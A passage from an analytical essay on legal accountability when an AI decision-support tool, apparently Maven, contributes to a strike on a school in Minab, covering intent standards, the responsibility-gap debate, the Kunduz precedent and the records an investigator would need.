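A state can breach the duty to verify through carelessness, but carelessness alone normally doesn't make an individual a war criminal. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and lawyers dispute whether recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is enough. The UN mission's finding on Minab relies on recklessness. The Statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court. A commander who honestly but foolishly trusted a tool might therefore face military discipline but no criminal charge.

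Developers are usually the hardest to hold legally responsible. American courts often protect military contractors from lawsuits over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. That last condition gives an investigator good reason to ask for the contractor's own test results.

### Whether decision support creates a gap

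The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can create a "responsibility gap", because neither their makers nor their users can predict what they will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for something outside their control. Decision support doesn't fit this argument exactly, because a person still orders the attack. The more plausible version is that the relevant knowledge is divided among several people. An engineer knows that the tool is unreliable on old data but not where anyone will use it. An analyst sees a nomination but not the age of the record behind it. A commander sees a target that two people have already approved. Each has some justification for relying on the others, and when the attack destroys a school full of children, no one person has the state of mind that a war crime requires.

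West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are enough, and rejects the idea of a gap. She sees the main task as defining what commanders need before they can answer for an AI system, which she says is predictability, training and discipline. On this view, there is always a chain of responsible people, because somebody bought the tool, somebody trained its users and somebody approved the attack.

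She is right about the state. If American forces fired the missiles in Minab without doing what was feasible to verify the target, the United States is responsible, whatever the software did. Command responsibility gives less support than her conclusion suggests, because it makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, and software can't commit a crime. If everyone below the commander was merely careless, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

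However, this gap in individual guilt is much older than AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military blamed human error and failures of process and equipment. It disciplined sixteen people and charged none of them with a crime. If a similar case involved an AI targeting tool, investigators would have more people to question, and each of those people would have had more reasons to trust somebody else.

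Armed forces can narrow the gap by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. If one named officer must confirm the age of every record behind a target, that officer can't later assume somebody else had done it. West also discusses a commitment in the US-led political declaration on military AI, under which a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit a system's data sources and design. That would help a military investigator, but it gives no access to the parents in Minab.

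### The records that would decide a case

For the Minab strike, a fairly short list of records could settle most of what is now in dispute.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| History of the site's database entry | Who last confirmed it as a military site, and where the 2019 note went |
| Strike plans from before Maven | Whether planners had already chosen the building |
| Maven's saved output for the site | Its rank, the data behind it and any warning about the data's age |
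| Log of who opened the file | Whether anyone looked at a recent picture, and for how long |
| Intelligence about the Iranian commander | Whether it existed, how old it was and who checked it |
| Approval, legal advice and recorded reasons | What the people who approved the strike thought they were attacking |
| Staffing decisions for the civilian-harm team | Who left the site without an assessment |

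An investigator has to read these records together. If the building was in a plan from 2018 and the log shows that nobody opened a newer picture, Maven's recommendation made little difference, and the main fault lies with the people who kept the list and those who approved it. If the building first appears in Maven's output just before the war, and the approver spent eleven seconds on it, both the tool and the approver contributed. If someone dismissed a warning, that would be the worst finding for them, because it is direct evidence that they knew of the risk.

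For Gaza, a random sample of a few hundred target files from the first weeks of the war would help more than another round of interviews. For each file, the investigator would need to know how long each person spent on it, what evidence they opened and the result of any strike. She would also need the names that reviewers rejected as targets, because a list of attacks omits them.

In both wars, the army under suspicion holds the records. Logging helps only if someone outside the chain of command can order the army to preserve the records, preferably within hours, because an update may overwrite the version of the model that people used. A missing log doesn't prove that an officer failed to look, and a criminal court should not convict her on that basis. A claim against a state can be different. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British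 destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, because Albania's exclusive control of its territory made direct proof hard to get. A court could apply the same reasoning to a state that alone controls the logs and won't produce them.
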